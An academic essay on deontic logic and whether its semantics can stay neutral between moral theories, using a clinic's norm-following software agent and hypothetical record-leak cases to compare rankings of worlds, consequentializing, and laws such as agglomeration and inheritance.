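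That is a fair defence of deontic logic's claim to be a logic, but it helps the clinic much less. The clinic's patients and staff mind if the agent's notation excludes their moral views, and a similar problem in temporal logic won't reassure them, because people who read a train timetable don't mind if the scheduling software assumes Newtonian time.

Innala's distinction between weak and strong non-neutrality is more useful. Under weak non-neutrality, different theories validate the same inferences but use different models. For example, the utilitarian and the lawyer rank worlds differently but share system G. This weak form should be acceptable to the clinic.

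Under strong non-neutrality, which inferences are valid depends on the moral theory. Kant held that we should act only on principles that we can will to be universal laws. In Innala's formal version, if one agent ought to do something under a certain condition, then every agent ought to do it under that condition, at any time. This inference is invalid in Fred Feldman's form of utilitarianism, which holds that agents ought to do what they do in the intrinsically best worlds still open to them, because different worlds are open to different people. If one nurse ought to stay late when the ward is short of staff, it doesn't follow that a nurse with a sick child at home ought to.

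Innala infers from cases like this that no deontic logic is neutral between all tenable moral theories. The argument has a gap, because a logic without Kant's law doesn't rule out Kant's theory. A Kantian can add the law as a premise. Only a logic that includes the law rules out a theory, by excluding those that reject it. So one could try to build a neutral logic by keeping only the laws that every tenable theory accepts, though there may be hardly any.

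Bengt Hansson tried to secure neutrality by reading Op as a report that a norm requiring p exists, so that a logician could study a code without endorsing it. Innala objects that such reports, read strictly, have no special logic. If the clinic's code contains the norm "lock the cabinet and set the alarm", it doesn't follow that the code contains a separate norm, "lock the cabinet". Legislators can even require one thing and fail to require something logically equivalent because they haven't noticed the equivalence. Only the inferences of propositional logic remain valid. A clinic could store its norms in this form and nobody would object, but the agent could derive almost nothing from them.

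Innala recommends ordering semantics as the best compromise and says it offers "relative neutrality". One formal structure generates many different logics, and the context determines the ranking. "John ought not to pour boiling water over Katie" is true on a moral ranking in most contexts. If John and Katie are engineers testing protective clothing, the relevant ranking reflects their professional duties, and the sentence may be false. The same truth condition covers both cases, but it works only for views that people can state as a ranking, so it doesn't help with the case of the doctor with two duties. This is a minor problem for Innala, who doesn't believe in moral dilemmas.

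Sayre-McCord had already reached a very similar conclusion in the 1986 article *Deontic Logic and the Priority of Moral Theory*. According to Innala, Sayre-McCord reached it independently, by examining what the theorems of deontic logic imply. The later paper on dilemmas fits that title, since it defends a theorem of SDL on moral grounds rather than using the theorem as evidence.

Whether a deontic logic is neutral affects what its proofs can establish. Innala says that when a general thesis about obligation holds in some deontic logics and fails in others, a proof of it probably establishes only that some of those logics presuppose it. If the logic people select for Bringsjord and colleagues' robots contains moral assumptions, the overseers need to know what those are before they rely on its proofs.

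### Single sentences and whole theories

Philosophers of language have since made the demand more precise by stating it as a condition on the meaning of words like "ought" and "should". Cariani (2016), in *Deontic Modals and Probabilities*, starts from practical theories, which are any theories that yield verdicts about what agents ought to do, or may do, given their circumstances, goals and information. Both the rules of chess and a theory of how to play chess well qualify.

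Cariani distinguishes two degrees of neutrality:

- The weaker degree is about single sentences. If it is a contingent matter whether an agent does something, then the sentence that the agent should do it must be consistent.
- The stronger degree is about sets of sentences. If a coherent practical theory entails a set of deontic sentences in some circumstances, then that set must be consistent.

"You should move that pawn" may be false under a theory of good play but true under one that takes into account your wish to lose quickly and go home. The meaning of "should" shouldn't decide between the two theories. Ordering semantics easily achieves the weaker degree of neutrality, since there is always some ranking that makes the sentence true.

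SDL achieves this too, which suggests that achieving it isn't worth much to a designer. Each sentence of the clinic's disclosure policy is consistent in SDL by itself, and the first translation leads to a contradiction only when the sentences are combined. SDL likewise allows each of the doctor's two duties, "the doctor ought to warn the partner" and "the doctor ought not to warn the partner", but not both together.

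The stronger degree of neutrality rules out both failures. It also rules out unwanted inferences, if a theory's denials count as verdicts. For example, in E, F and G, clinic staff who accept both the ban on disclosure and its exception for court orders can't consistently deny that there ought not to be an order. This counterexample to the best-worlds rule comes from an ordinary policy rather than an exotic moral theory.

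Cariani doesn't require a semantics to accommodate every agent. An agent who always picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad is extremely cautious but coherent, and a semantics that ties "should" to expected value (the probability-weighted average value of the outcomes) misdescribes what that agent believes. But a semantics doesn't need to give a consistent meaning to the "shoulds" of an agent who tries to make the worst outcome as bad as possible.

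Cariani's discussion also offers a useful standard for showing that a semantics is biased: one must identify a specific coherent theory that it excludes in a specific context. Pointing out that the truth condition mentions the "best" worlds isn't enough. By this standard, van Fraassen's conjecture about utilitarian logicians doesn't show bias, but the example of the doctor is evidence of it if a theory with dilemmas can be coherent.

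### What competent speakers have to accept

Charlow (2018), in *Decision-theoretic relativity in deontic modality*, gives the name Substantive Neutrality to the principle that a theory of meaning for "ought" should aspire to neutrality about substantive normative questions. Charlow's reason is that semantics describes what people know when they know a language. "You ought to perform the action with the best outcome" may be true, but people who deny it still know what "ought" means. In Charlow's more precise version, the theory should not take sides on a normative question if, for every answer to it, a competent speaker could fail to accept that answer even tacitly.

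By this test, even some innocent-looking principles are substantive. Suppose an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others, each black or yellow in an unknown proportion. In one game you can bet on red or on black, and in another you can bet on "red or yellow" or on "black or yellow". Most people think they ought to choose red in the first game and "black or yellow" in the second, because they know the odds of those bets. But the second game differs from the first only in that a yellow ball now wins whichever bet you choose. By Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, this gives you no reason to switch from red to black, so the principle forbids the popular pair of choices. Savage considered the majority irrational, while other decision theorists have rejected the principle, though both sides plainly understand the word "ought".

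Charlow argues that "ought" doesn't work like "water", which people used competently for centuries without knowing that it referred to H2O. If it did, the meaning of "ought" might settle the sure-thing principle without our knowing. Charlow's example is set in 1784, just after Henry Cavendish's experiments on the composition of water. Two people argue about whether an unfamiliar liquid is water, although nobody yet knows quite what the experiments have shown. Both are being irresponsible, since neither knows what "water" refers to. People who argue about the urn don't seem to be making that mistake. They are expressing different views about how to decide, and no discovery about the word would show that one of them had misused it.

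I find this convincing about English. But a clinic that adopts a notation can stipulate what O means, and it can't drop every law that some competent speaker rejects. Charlow acknowledges a tension here, since a semantics needs some normative assumptions to explain why people find certain inferences good. A reasoning agent needs inferences even more than a linguist does. The test is still useful to the clinic because staff will read O as "ought" however the manual defines it, so the manual should at least list the laws that a competent reader could doubt.

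### Two ways of refusing the demand

One theorem of SDL that competent people doubt is O(a ∧ b) → Oa. Suppose your former partner invites you to their wedding. The best thing would be to go and behave well, but if you went you would behave badly, and staying at home would be better than that. Some philosophers say that you ought to go and behave, but deny that you ought to go. Nair (2021), in *Deontic Logic and Ethics*, uses this theorem to explain how the neutrality objection differs from the usual paradoxes. A paradox is supposed to show that a theorem is false, whereas the neutrality objection applies even if the theorem is true, as long as some genuine ethical theory denies it. Similarly, everyone agrees that something exists, but some logicians object to having this as a theorem of predicate logic because they think it is an empirical matter.

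Nair offers two answers. The conciliatory one is to let the objector reserve the word "logic" for whatever is neutral. Systems like SDL are then formal theories of obligation, which logicians study with the methods of logic. These theories don't have to be neutral, but they also lose any special authority and must be weighed against the arguments of moral philosophers. Their simplicity and explanatory power still count in their favour.

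The other answer, which Nair prefers but doesn't claim to have established, is that the demand is misguided even for logic in the strictest sense. On this view, a competent and clear-headed person could reject any set of truths. Logic is a very abstract theory of reality and should be judged by all the evidence, including moral arguments. Moral theories should in turn be judged in light of the arguments for a particular deontic logic.

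This may well be the right view for someone who wants to know the true logic of obligation, but the clinic needs a common notation because its people disagree and can't wait until they agree. Suppose that Sayre-McCord is right and there are no moral dilemmas. Then a logic with axiom D is correct on this point, but the doctor who believes in dilemmas still works at the clinic and can't write down the norms she would contribute.

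Nair's conciliatory answer suits the clinic better. If a contested law has no special authority, the specification can list it as a premise, with the name of whoever proposed it. Staff who reject dilemmas can add a rule against them to their own part of the code. An auditor can then see which conclusions depend on that rule.

### The neutrality that a specification language requires

I think the clinic needs Cariani's stronger degree of neutrality, limited to the theories of the people whose norms go into the agent. Van Fraassen's demand covers every tenable position, including those nobody at the clinic holds, and it would be hard to know when a notation had met it. A designer can test the limited version. Each party writes down its verdicts on a range of cases, with its denials, and a program searches for a model in which all of that party's sentences are true. If there is none, either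 the party has contradicted itself or one of the notation's laws rules out its position. Passing this test doesn't guarantee anything about cases that were left out.

The verdicts of different parties don't have to be consistent. The clinic wants to find out when data-protection law conflicts with its own rules, and if the notation allows both Op and O¬p, a program can find these conflicts by searching for pairs of that form. The notation must also keep a conflict from generating unrelated obligations. Deleting axiom D from SDL isn't enough, because a single conflict then makes everything obligatory, which the doctor who has two duties surely doesn't believe.

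Keeping contested laws out of the shared notation means that the agent can derive less from the shared part. Somebody still has to decide which of the added premises the agent will act on when they lead to different actions. The notation makes that decision visible, so people can argue about it.

The clinic also has to judge which theories are coherent. Ross would have said that the doctor's theory isn't, and a designer who agreed with Ross could keep axiom D and report that the notation had passed every test. Sayre-McCord, while arguing against dilemmas, gives the better reason for accepting the doctor's theory as coherent, which is that the two duties contradict each other only if one adds principles that the doctor rejects.

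## Writing rival moral theories as rankings of worlds

Utilitarianism is easy to write as a ranking of worlds. Fred Feldman's 1986 version, which Innala calls world utilitarianism, ranks possible worlds by intrinsic value, or how good each world is in itself. This ranking is the same for everybody and never changes. The accessible worlds, those an agent can still bring about, vary between agents and over time. An agent ought to make p true if some accessible world with p is better than every accessible world without p. Cresswell's *Even Modal Realists Should Do the Best They Can* (2005) applies this to a drowning child whom only Roz can reach by boat. Roz ought to row out if some accessible world in which the child is saved is better than every accessible world in which the child drowns.

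This is the comparison rule from ordering semantics with a particular ranking and a limit on which worlds count. Because obligations now have a time attached, the clinic's ban on disclosure is true before a disclosure and the duty to notify is true after it, so an auditor can keep both. In *Prima Facie Obligation and Doing the Best One Can*, Zimmerman (1995) calls the inference behind the later duty "necessity detachment". If an agent ought to do something given p, and can no longer make p false, then the agent ought to do that thing.

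### Kantian and pluralist rankings

Zimmerman ranks worlds by the value each has for a given agent at a given time, rather than by intrinsic value, and leaves open where that value comes from. In Ross's pluralism, it could combine several independent values. Kant's theory also fits, although it is the standard example of a theory that doesn't judge acts by their results.

Suppose Kant's theory requires three things of the clinic's agent today: to keep an appointment, to answer a doctor truthfully and to notify a patient. The agent can do or omit each, which makes eight worlds. Zimmerman describes three ways to rank them:

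- Full compliance has value 1, and every other world has value 0.
- Worlds rank by the number of breaches, so one world comes first, three tie for second, three tie for third, and one comes last.
- Some breaches count for more than others, so that a lie might rank below a missed appointment.

The simplest ranking has the same problem as SDL. Once the agent has lied to the doctor, every remaining world has value 0, so none is better than any other and the agent has no duties left. A Kantian who believes in contrary-to-duty obligations needs one of the finer rankings. To build any of the three rankings, a person or a program such as a theorem prover must first work out which acts fail Kant's test.

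Pluralists think an overridden duty still counts for something. If the doctor rightly warns the patient's partner about the infection, the doctor still had a duty of confidentiality, but the ranking gives only the final verdict. Zimmerman recovers the overridden duty by comparing each world in which the doctor keeps the secret with a world that is as similar as possible except that the doctor doesn't keep it. If the world in which the doctor keeps the secret is better in every pair, the duty exists, even if something else outweighs it. The designer therefore has to supply a measure of similarity between worlds as well as a ranking, and Zimmerman doesn't analyse the notion of similarity.

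### One leak to prevent five

Constraints are harder to write as rankings of worlds. A constraint forbids an act even when the act would prevent several acts of the same kind. Suppose two software agents, A and B, can both read patients' records. B is about to leak five of them, and A can stop B only by leaking one.

| World | Leaks by A | Leaks by B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leaks | 1 | 0 | 1 |
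| A refrains | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Suppose A can prevent five leaks by leaking once. If worlds with fewer total leaks rank higher, A ought to leak. A constraint against leaking forbids this, so a ranking that represents the constraint must put the world in which A refrains first. Treating leaks as terribly bad doesn't produce that ranking, because five leaks are still worse than one.

Suppose B must choose between the same two worlds. The constraint applies to B too, and B complies with it only in the world where A leaks. That world must therefore come first for B and last for A. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, uses a similar pair of worlds to show that no single ranking can serve both agents. The usual remedy is an agent-relative ranking, which may differ from one agent to another. Zimmerman draws the same conclusion from Bernard Williams's story of Jim, who can stop a captain from killing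 a group of prisoners only by killing one of them himself. For a Kantian, Jim's own wrongdoing must count against a world in Jim's ranking in a way it doesn't in anyone else's.

The weight of A's own leaks depends on how strict the constraint is. If each counts as much as ten of B's, A must not leak one record to stop B from leaking five, because 10 is worse than 5. But if B were about to leak fifty, A would have to leak the one, because 50 is worse than 10. An absolute constraint needs lexical priority, meaning that A's ranking compares A's own leaks first and uses B's only to break ties.

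One could try to keep a single ranking by treating any leak made to prevent other leaks as ten times worse, whoever makes it. This gives the right answer in the original case. It fails if A's preventive leak would stop five other agents from each making a preventive leak. A's leak then counts as 10 and the five it prevents count as 50, so the ranking favors A's leak. Some philosophers, however, deny that constraints need agent-relative values. Dougherty's *Agent-neutral deontology* (2011) argues that deontology can be agent-neutral, and Howard's *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View* defends a form of consequentialism that combines constraints with agent-neutral value.

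The five leaks might also be A's own. Suppose that this morning A started a job that will publish five records tonight. A can no longer cancel it, but an engineer could if A leaked one record to the engineer this afternoon. If worlds are ranked by the number of leaks A commits, A must leak the record, since one is fewer than five. *The Intrapersonal Paradox of Deontology (2019)* denies that agents may break a constraint to minimise their own violations, and proposes a view that is relative to both agent and time. On such a view, A's ranking could give priority to avoiding this afternoon's leak this afternoon and tonight's leaks tonight, so the order of the two worlds would reverse. *A Diachronic Consistency Argument for Minimizing One's Own Rights Violations* argues instead that people have a duty to violate fewer rights now if they would otherwise violate more later. If that is right, the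 ranking needs to be relative only to A, and not also to time.

The example depends on A being unable to hold back tonight. If A could hold back, a world with no leaks would be accessible, and on Feldman's condition A ought to bring that world about, even if A is in fact going to leak. This view is called possibilism. Actualists compare what would happen after each choice. If A would leak five records tonight unless it leaks one now, they conclude that it ought to leak one now. According to Nair, standard forms of consequentialism imply the actualist answer. Possibilists and actualists can agree on the whole ranking and still disagree about what A ought to do, so the ranking doesn't fully specify a moral theory.

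### Kant's universal laws as a formula

The same case shows how Kant's demand for universal laws fails in Feldman's theory. Writing Os,t for what agent s ought to do at time t, Innala expresses the demand as a schema:

- Os,t(q/p) → Ox,u(q/p), for every agent x and every time u

Agents can have different obligations even at the same time. Suppose a third agent, C, can stop B by revoking its password, and worlds with fewer total leaks rank higher for every agent. Given that B is about to leak five records, A ought to leak one, because A can only choose between one leak and five. C ought to leak nothing, because C can bring about a world without leaks.

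A Kantian could reply that the condition was incomplete. If the condition is "B is about to leak five records, and the agent can stop this only by leaking one", C doesn't meet it, so the counterexample fails. The schema's implications also depend on how one reads q. If q is the fixed sentence "A leaks nothing", the schema turns A's duty into a duty for B and C to keep A from leaking, and anyone who believes in constraints must reject it. If q is "the agent leaks nothing", where "the agent" is whoever the rule is being applied to, the same rule applies to everyone, although each agent ranks the worlds differently.

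### Consequentializing

Philosophers call recasting moral theories as rankings "consequentializing". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this means finding a ranking of outcomes that gives the same, or nearly the same, verdicts as the original theory when combined with the rule that agents should bring about the best outcome. James Dreier's method, which Brown quotes, is to take the features of an action that the theory treats as relevant and "build them into the consequences". If the theory holds that promises bind, a broken promise counts as a bad consequence. If it bans breaking promises absolutely, avoiding that consequence gets lexical priority. Portmore (2007), in *Consequentializing moral theories*, argues that this works for any plausible theory.

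Most people who have written rival moral theories as rankings of worlds wanted a form of consequentialism without utilitarianism's counterintuitive verdicts. Dreier instead wanted to help defenders of common-sense morality, who seem to hold that people must sometimes do less good than they could. A suitable ranking removes the apparent paradox in that view.

Mark Schroeder doubts that relative rankings make sense. A's ranking would have to measure what is "good relative to A", which is different from what is good overall and from what is good for A, who may gain nothing by refraining. It isn't clear that there is any such concept. According to a review of Portmore's later book, *Commonsense Consequentialism*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Portmore responds by keeping the relative ranking but no longer describing it as a ranking of better and worse. This suits a software designer, since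 a program needs only the order. But the ranking then explains less, because "this world ranks higher" no longer means that anything about the world is better.

Even if a ranking gives the right verdicts, others object to how it explains them. S. Andrew Schroeder (2010), in *You Don't Have to Do What's Best!*, reports the complaint that a relative ranking can mimic a constraint but bases it on the wrong sort of consideration. A critic might say that A should keep the record private because of what it owes the patient, not because of how it ranks worlds. Portmore has since argued that consequentialism with a Kantian theory of value accounts for constraints more plausibly than the standard view does. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* treats whether philosophers should consequentialize a theory as a more important question than whether they can.

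### Brown's three conditions

Brown set out to show that some theories can't be consequentialized, even on a definition meant to make it as easy as possible. In Brown's model, an agent faces a finite set of worlds, and a moral theory determines which of them the agent may choose. The theory is consequentialist if exactly one complete ranking yields its verdicts for all agents and all sets, where "complete" means that of any two worlds, at least one is as good as the other. Brown proves that this is equivalent to three conditions together:

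- Agent neutrality: any two agents who face the same set of worlds may choose the same ones.
- No moral dilemmas: there is always at least one world that the agent may choose.
- Dominance: if an agent may choose x but not y from one set, then that agent may not choose y from any set that contains x.

The proof also shows how to construct the ranking. World x ranks at least as high as world y if the agent may choose x when those are the only two options. If there are no dilemmas, the agent may choose at least one world from every pair, so every pair is ranked. Dominance then makes the ranking transitive and extends it to choices from larger sets, and agent neutrality makes the same ranking apply to every agent. A designer could question the clinic's staff about pairs of worlds in the same way.

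Constraints violate agent neutrality, as the case of A and B shows. This result depends on Brown's stipulation that any agent could face any set of worlds. Brown concedes that in realistic situations, two agents might never have the same worlds to choose from, and agent neutrality would then exclude nothing. Theories with genuine dilemmas violate the second condition.

Dominance excludes satisficing theories, which require only that an agent do well enough. In Brown's example, an agent may choose any world with at least 80 per cent as much well-being as each alternative. If the available worlds have 100, 80 and 120 units of well-being, the agent may choose 100 or 120. If a world with 60 replaces the one with 120, the agent may choose 100 or 80. So 80 is wrong in the first set and permissible in the second, although 100 is available and permissible in both.

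These limits matter less to a designer than to a philosopher. Brown rejects agent-relative rankings because too many of them always fit. No verdict depends on how a world from A's point of view compares with a world from B's, so one can order such pairs in any way, and "the good" no longer names a single thing. The clinic doesn't need a single good, because it can give A one ranking and B another.

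Satisficing isn't a serious obstacle either, provided that rankings may leave some pairs of worlds unranked. One world then ranks above another only if the other has less than 80 per cent of its well-being, and agents may choose any world that no available world ranks above. This reproduces all of satisficing's verdicts. Brown objects that one then can't tell whether two worlds are equally good or incomparable, but the agent would act the same way in either case.

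A theory that Ted Sider proposed, self-other utilitarianism, is a real obstacle. It lets people sacrifice their own interests by permitting an act if it maximises either everyone's total well-being or the total for everyone except the agent. Suppose a nurse has three options at the end of a shift:

| Option | Nurse's well-being | Patient's well-being | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go home | 10 | 0 | 10 |
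| Stay for an hour | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Stay all night | 0 | 8 | 8 |

The nurse may go home, which gives the highest total, or stay all night, which is best for the patient. Staying for an hour is neither, so it is wrong. But if either of the other options is unavailable, staying for an hour becomes permissible. Brown is mistaken in saying that an incomplete ranking can match this theory too. To make staying for an hour wrong, a ranking would have to put one of the other options above it. Staying for an hour would then also be wrong when that option was the only alternative. The problem remains even if the ranking is for this nurse alone.

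Portmore's thesis covers only plausible theories, and one could reply that a theory that forbids such a sensible compromise isn't plausible. But Brown notes that Portmore has advanced a variant that violates dominance in the same way.

### A representation that keeps the reasons

*What Matters and How it Matters* (Dietrich and List 2017) discusses an example from Amartya Sen in which it is impolite to take the biggest piece of cake. A guest offered a big, a medium and a small piece may take the medium or the small one, but if only the medium and small pieces are left, the guest may take only the small one. A ranking of the pieces would have to put the medium one both level with the small one and below it.

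One can always get around this by describing the options more fully, for instance as "the medium piece when there is a bigger one". If every description includes the whole situation, no option occurs in two situations, and a ranking can match any verdicts. Dietrich and List call such a ranking "completely uninformative", since it only restates the verdicts. It would not help an agent in a situation the designer hadn't listed.

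A moral theory can be represented by the properties that matter in each situation and a weighing relation that specifies which sets of properties outweigh others. An option is permissible if its relevant properties outweigh or tie with those of every alternative. Some properties depend only on the option, such as a meal being vegetarian. Others also depend on the situation, such as a piece of cake being the biggest on offer. Including properties of the second kind makes it easy to write a rule about the biggest piece of cake.

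Dietrich and List also work through Jim's case, and their solution carries over to A and B. It depends on how many records leak and whether the agent who is choosing leaks any of them. Fewer leaks outweigh more, but an option in which the chooser leaks always loses to one in which the chooser doesn't. A's leak counts as the chooser's when A chooses, and B's leaks do when B chooses, so the two agents can share one weighing relation. The representation shows an auditor why A refused to leak, whereas a ranking shows only that one world is above another.

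Moral theories can give the same verdicts for different reasons. Ethical egoism, the view that all agents should pursue their own interests, can take two forms in this framework that give identical verdicts. In one, A's welfare matters when A chooses and B's welfare matters when B chooses. In the other, the same property matters whoever is choosing: the chooser's own welfare. Dietrich and List prove that every theory they can represent has a version in which the same properties matter in all situations, although some of those properties may have to depend on the situation.

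According to Dietrich and List, Dreier thinks that the differences between theories with the same verdicts matter little. Dietrich and List compare this to the view that a scientific theory only has to fit the observations. Portmore, whom they quote, agrees with them that two such theories can still differ about what makes acts right. This difference matters in practice when somebody revises the clinic's code. If a new law permits the release of anonymised records, a designer who has stored the property "leak by the chooser" can narrow its definition. A designer who has stored only a ranking would have to find and move every affected world, without a record of why it was ranked where it was.

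The representation can also trivially match any set of verdicts if "being this option in this situation" may count as a relevant property. Dietrich and List therefore need to restrict the list of candidate properties, and people with different moral views may disagree about what belongs on it.

### Turning values into rules

One can also convert in the opposite direction. Sileno and Zurek (2026), in *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs*, sketched an architecture for governing AI systems that keeps norms and values separate. Norms are constraints that determine which actions are acceptable in each state. Values score each action, and the agent takes the acceptable action with the highest score. The architecture can represent a purely consequentialist agent as one without constraints and a purely rule-following agent as one with nothing to maximise.

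If A's score is minus the total number of leaks, leaking gets −1 and refraining gets −5, so without constraints A leaks. A constraint against leaking removes that option before the scores are compared. As long as some action is acceptable, the outcome is the same as with lexical priority. If no action is acceptable, a lexical ranking still picks out the least bad one. Sileno and Zurek instead treat this case as an unresolved conflict, so the agent needs further rules about which norm to set aside.

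They add that one can recast a value-based agent "lossily" as a rule-following one, by obliging it to take the best action in each state or by forbidding every action that scores below some threshold. For A, the obligation would be to leak the record, and a threshold of −3 would forbid refraining. The recast agent loses the freedom to revise its scores as feedback comes in. Suppose A learns from experience that B never carries out such leaks. The score for refraining then rises from −5 to 0, so a value-based agent keeps the record private, while an agent with the stored rule still leaks it needlessly.

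## The logical laws that a ranking brings with it

A ranking that gives all of a theory's verdicts can still misrepresent the theory, because the truth conditions for "ought" also validate inferences, and whoever uses the notation has to accept those too. Four principles cause most of the disputes:

- No conflicts: Op → ¬O¬p
- Agglomeration: (Op ∧ Oq) → O(p ∧ q)
- Inheritance: O(p ∧ q) → Op
- Completeness: of any two worlds, at least one is at least as good as the other

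The ban on conflicts is axiom D. Since logically equivalent sentences can replace each other, inheritance means that whatever a duty implies is also a duty. Completeness is a condition on the ranking rather than a formula, but the validity of several formulas depends on it.

### No conflicts

Suppose a doctor learns that a patient has a dangerous infection, and let w stand for "the doctor warns the patient's partner". If the duty to warn and the duty of confidentiality both hold, Ow and O¬w are both true. As long as there is a best world, the best-worlds rule excludes this for the same reason SDL does.

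The comparison rule doesn't use best worlds, so it needs another way to exclude conflicts. In *Preference Semantics for Deontic Logic Part I*, the logician Lou Goble (2003) uses a version on which Op is true if there is a world with p such that p also holds in every world at least as good. Suppose world a makes Ow true and world b makes O¬w true, so a contains a warning and b doesn't. If the ranking is complete, one of them is at least as good as the other. If a is at least as good as b, then a must also contain no warning, which is a contradiction. If b is at least as good as a, then b must also contain a warning, which is again a contradiction. A complete ranking therefore excludes conflicts, while Goble's logic P allows them because it doesn't require completeness.

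Defenders of the ban usually say that in an apparent conflict one duty overrides the other. The pluralist W. D. Ross described someone who has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose and then comes across a serious accident. The duty to help the victims overrides the promise. Two other well-known examples are harder to explain this way because neither duty plainly overrides the other. Ruth Barcan Marcus imagined twins in mortal danger and a rescuer who can save either but not both. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student during the Second World War who felt he had to join the Free French forces and also had to stay at home with his mother.

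Suppose the clinic therefore deletes D. E. J. Lemmon proposed this in 1962, together with giving up the principle that "ought" implies "can". Goble works out the consequences in a chapter on conflicts that Gabbay, Horty and colleagues published in *Handbook of Deontic Logic and Normative Systems*. Let q stand for "the doctor sells the record":

1. The doctor's two duties are Ow and O¬w.
2. Agglomeration gives O(w ∧ ¬w).
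3. Since w ∧ ¬w is a contradiction, it is logically equivalent to q ∧ w ∧ ¬w, so O(q ∧ w ∧ ¬w).
4. Inheritance gives Oq.

Any other sentence would have done in place of q, so a single conflict makes everything obligatory. Logicians call this deontic explosion.

Innala does not see this explosion as a problem, because obligations belong to an agent at a time. It would affect only this doctor during this emergency, and moral distinctions could return afterwards. Innala even considers the statement that there is no way to act morally "an excellent characterisation of such dilemmatic situations". That may be a fair description of the doctor's situation, but it does not help with software. A program that acts on whatever it can prove obligatory would have a proof, at that moment, that it ought to sell the record.

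Innala was answering Richard Routley and Val Plumwood, who believed in dilemmas and blocked the third step. They used a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not imply every sentence. Such a logic also has to give up disjunctive syllogism, the inference from "p or q" and "not p" to q. Otherwise a contradiction would again imply every sentence, because p implies "p or q", which together with "not p" yields any q. Losing this inference is a serious problem for anyone who has to combine norms.

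### Agglomeration

Agglomeration, the inference from Op and Oq to O(p ∧ q), is almost trivial under the best-worlds rule, because if p and q each hold in all the best worlds, so does p ∧ q. Goble's version of the comparison rule validates agglomeration only if the ranking is complete and transitive. In that case, the better of the two worlds that make Op and Oq true, respectively, also makes O(p ∧ q) true.

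Bernard Williams suggested in 1965 that believers in dilemmas should reject this law, and Marcus later took up the idea. The doctor can warn the partner or keep the secret, but not both, so each duty on its own is consistent with the principle that "ought" implies "can". Agglomeration combines them into one impossible duty, so it excludes dilemmas even without D, unless one also gives up "ought implies can".

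John Horty gives an example of an inference that is lost without agglomeration. The law requires a man called Smith to fight in the army or perform alternative national service, and his conscience or religion forbids him to fight. Smith evidently ought to perform the alternative service. Deriving this conclusion requires agglomeration to combine the two duties. The derivation also relies on disjunctive syllogism, so it fails in the usual paraconsistent logics. The clinic's agent needs inferences like this all the time. If data-protection law requires it to encrypt or delete a record, and the clinic's own rules forbid deletion, it should conclude that it ought to encrypt the record.

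Van Fraassen considered a compromise in 1973, which was to combine two duties only when one could fulfil both. This permits the inference about encryption and blocks the second step of the explosion. But van der Torre and Tan (2000), in *Two-Phase Deontic Logic*, show that the explosion finds another route:

1. Ow gives O(w ∨ q) by inheritance.
2. The doctor could fulfil O(w ∨ q) and O¬w together, by selling the record and not warning the partner, so O((w ∨ q) ∧ ¬w).
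3. Inheritance gives Oq.

They solve this by fixing the order of the steps. An obligation starts in phase one, where the agent may combine it with others. It can then pass to phase two, where the agent may extract its consequences but no longer combine it. The agent can still derive the duty to encrypt, because that derivation combines before it extracts. It can't derive the duty to sell the record, because that derivation combines O(w ∨ q) after extracting it.

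The order of combining norms and drawing conclusions from them matters in harmless cases too. Suppose the law requires the agent to notify the patient and either encrypt or delete the record, while the clinic's rules forbid it to notify the patient or delete the record. The two norms conflict over notifying the patient, but most people would still expect the agent to encrypt the record, since the conflict doesn't affect that. Yet the agent can't combine the full norms, because nobody could obey both. It can derive "encrypt or delete" from one and "do not delete" from the other, but the required order doesn't let it combine norms after drawing conclusions from them. Goble's chapter in Gabbay and colleagues gives a case of the same form about taxes and military service, and leaves open whether an adequate logic must deliver the conclusion.

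### Inheritance

Inheritance holds whatever conditions are placed on the ranking. The truth conditions compare whole worlds, and p is true in every world where p ∧ q is true. Whatever makes O(p ∧ q) true therefore also makes Op true, whether or not the ranking is complete.

The best-known objection comes from the Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross, who pointed out in 1941 that if you ought to post a letter, it follows that you ought to post it or burn it. The usual reply is that the conclusion is true but unhelpful to mention. Burning the letter satisfies the derived duty but violates the original one. This reply works well for an agent that checks each action against all its duties, but an agent that takes its derived duties one at a time and looks for the easiest way to meet each might well burn the letter.

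A second objection is much older. The medieval theologian Stephen Langton observed that a man who wills to visit his sick father doesn't will that his father be sick. Likewise, visiting a sick father implies that he is sick, but a duty to visit him doesn't imply that he ought to be. Van Fraassen answered a modern version, about bandaging a robbery victim, by making the duty conditional. In Langton's case, the son ought to visit his father given that the father is sick. All that follows is that, given that the father is sick, it ought to be that he is sick, which is an instance of the axiom O(p/p).

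Zimmerman's wedding invitation is harder to settle by adding a condition. The guest could go (g) and behave (b), which would be best, but would misbehave if they went. The best-worlds rule makes O(g ∧ b) true and therefore Og, so under this rule the guest ought to accept, as possibilists also hold.

The actualist rule, as Nair states it for standard consequentialism, is that one ought to do something exactly if its outcome is better than the outcome of not doing it. Applied to the invitation, it gives three verdicts:

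- O(g ∧ b) is true. If the guest went and behaved, that would be the best outcome, so it beats whatever would happen otherwise.
- Og is false. If the guest went, the guest would misbehave, which is worse than declining.
- O¬g is true, for the same reason.

So inheritance fails. Agglomeration also fails, because the guest ought to decline and also ought to go and behave, and nobody can do both. The ban on conflicts still holds in the form Op → ¬O¬p, because declining isn't simply the negation of going and behaving.

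In this case, ranking semantics excludes the standard form of consequentialism and leaves room for the possibilist kind, such as Feldman's, although people often suspect that it favours consequentialists. An actualist needs to know what would happen if the guest accepted, and a list of worlds from best to worst doesn't contain that information. A designer could add a function from each act to the world that would result from it and let "ought" compare those worlds, but the verdicts would then depend on predictions about the agent's own later conduct. Alternatively, the designer could keep the truth condition and remove the world where the guest goes and behaves, on the ground that it won't come about. The ranking then yields the verdict that the guest ought to decline, and inheritance still holds, but the guest no longer has any duty to go and behave. Someone deciding whether to give an unreliable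 program access to patient records would probably want the actualist's answer. An auditor asking whether the program did wrong after it got access would want to keep the world where it behaved.

Several logicians have tried to weaken inheritance instead of the other laws. Dropping it altogether stops the explosion, but an agent that ought to log a request and encrypt a record could no longer conclude that it ought to log the request. Goble once proposed allowing the inference only when the original duty doesn't conflict with another. This works well when there is no conflict, but it can block harmless inferences when there is one. Suppose the law requires the agent to notify the patient and log the request, and the clinic's rules require it not to notify the patient and to encrypt the record. At least one of these compound duties counts as conflicted, so the agent can't infer both that it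 ought to log the request and that it ought to encrypt the record, although neither duty is in dispute. In the handbook chapter, Goble reports having once been more optimistic about the proposal.

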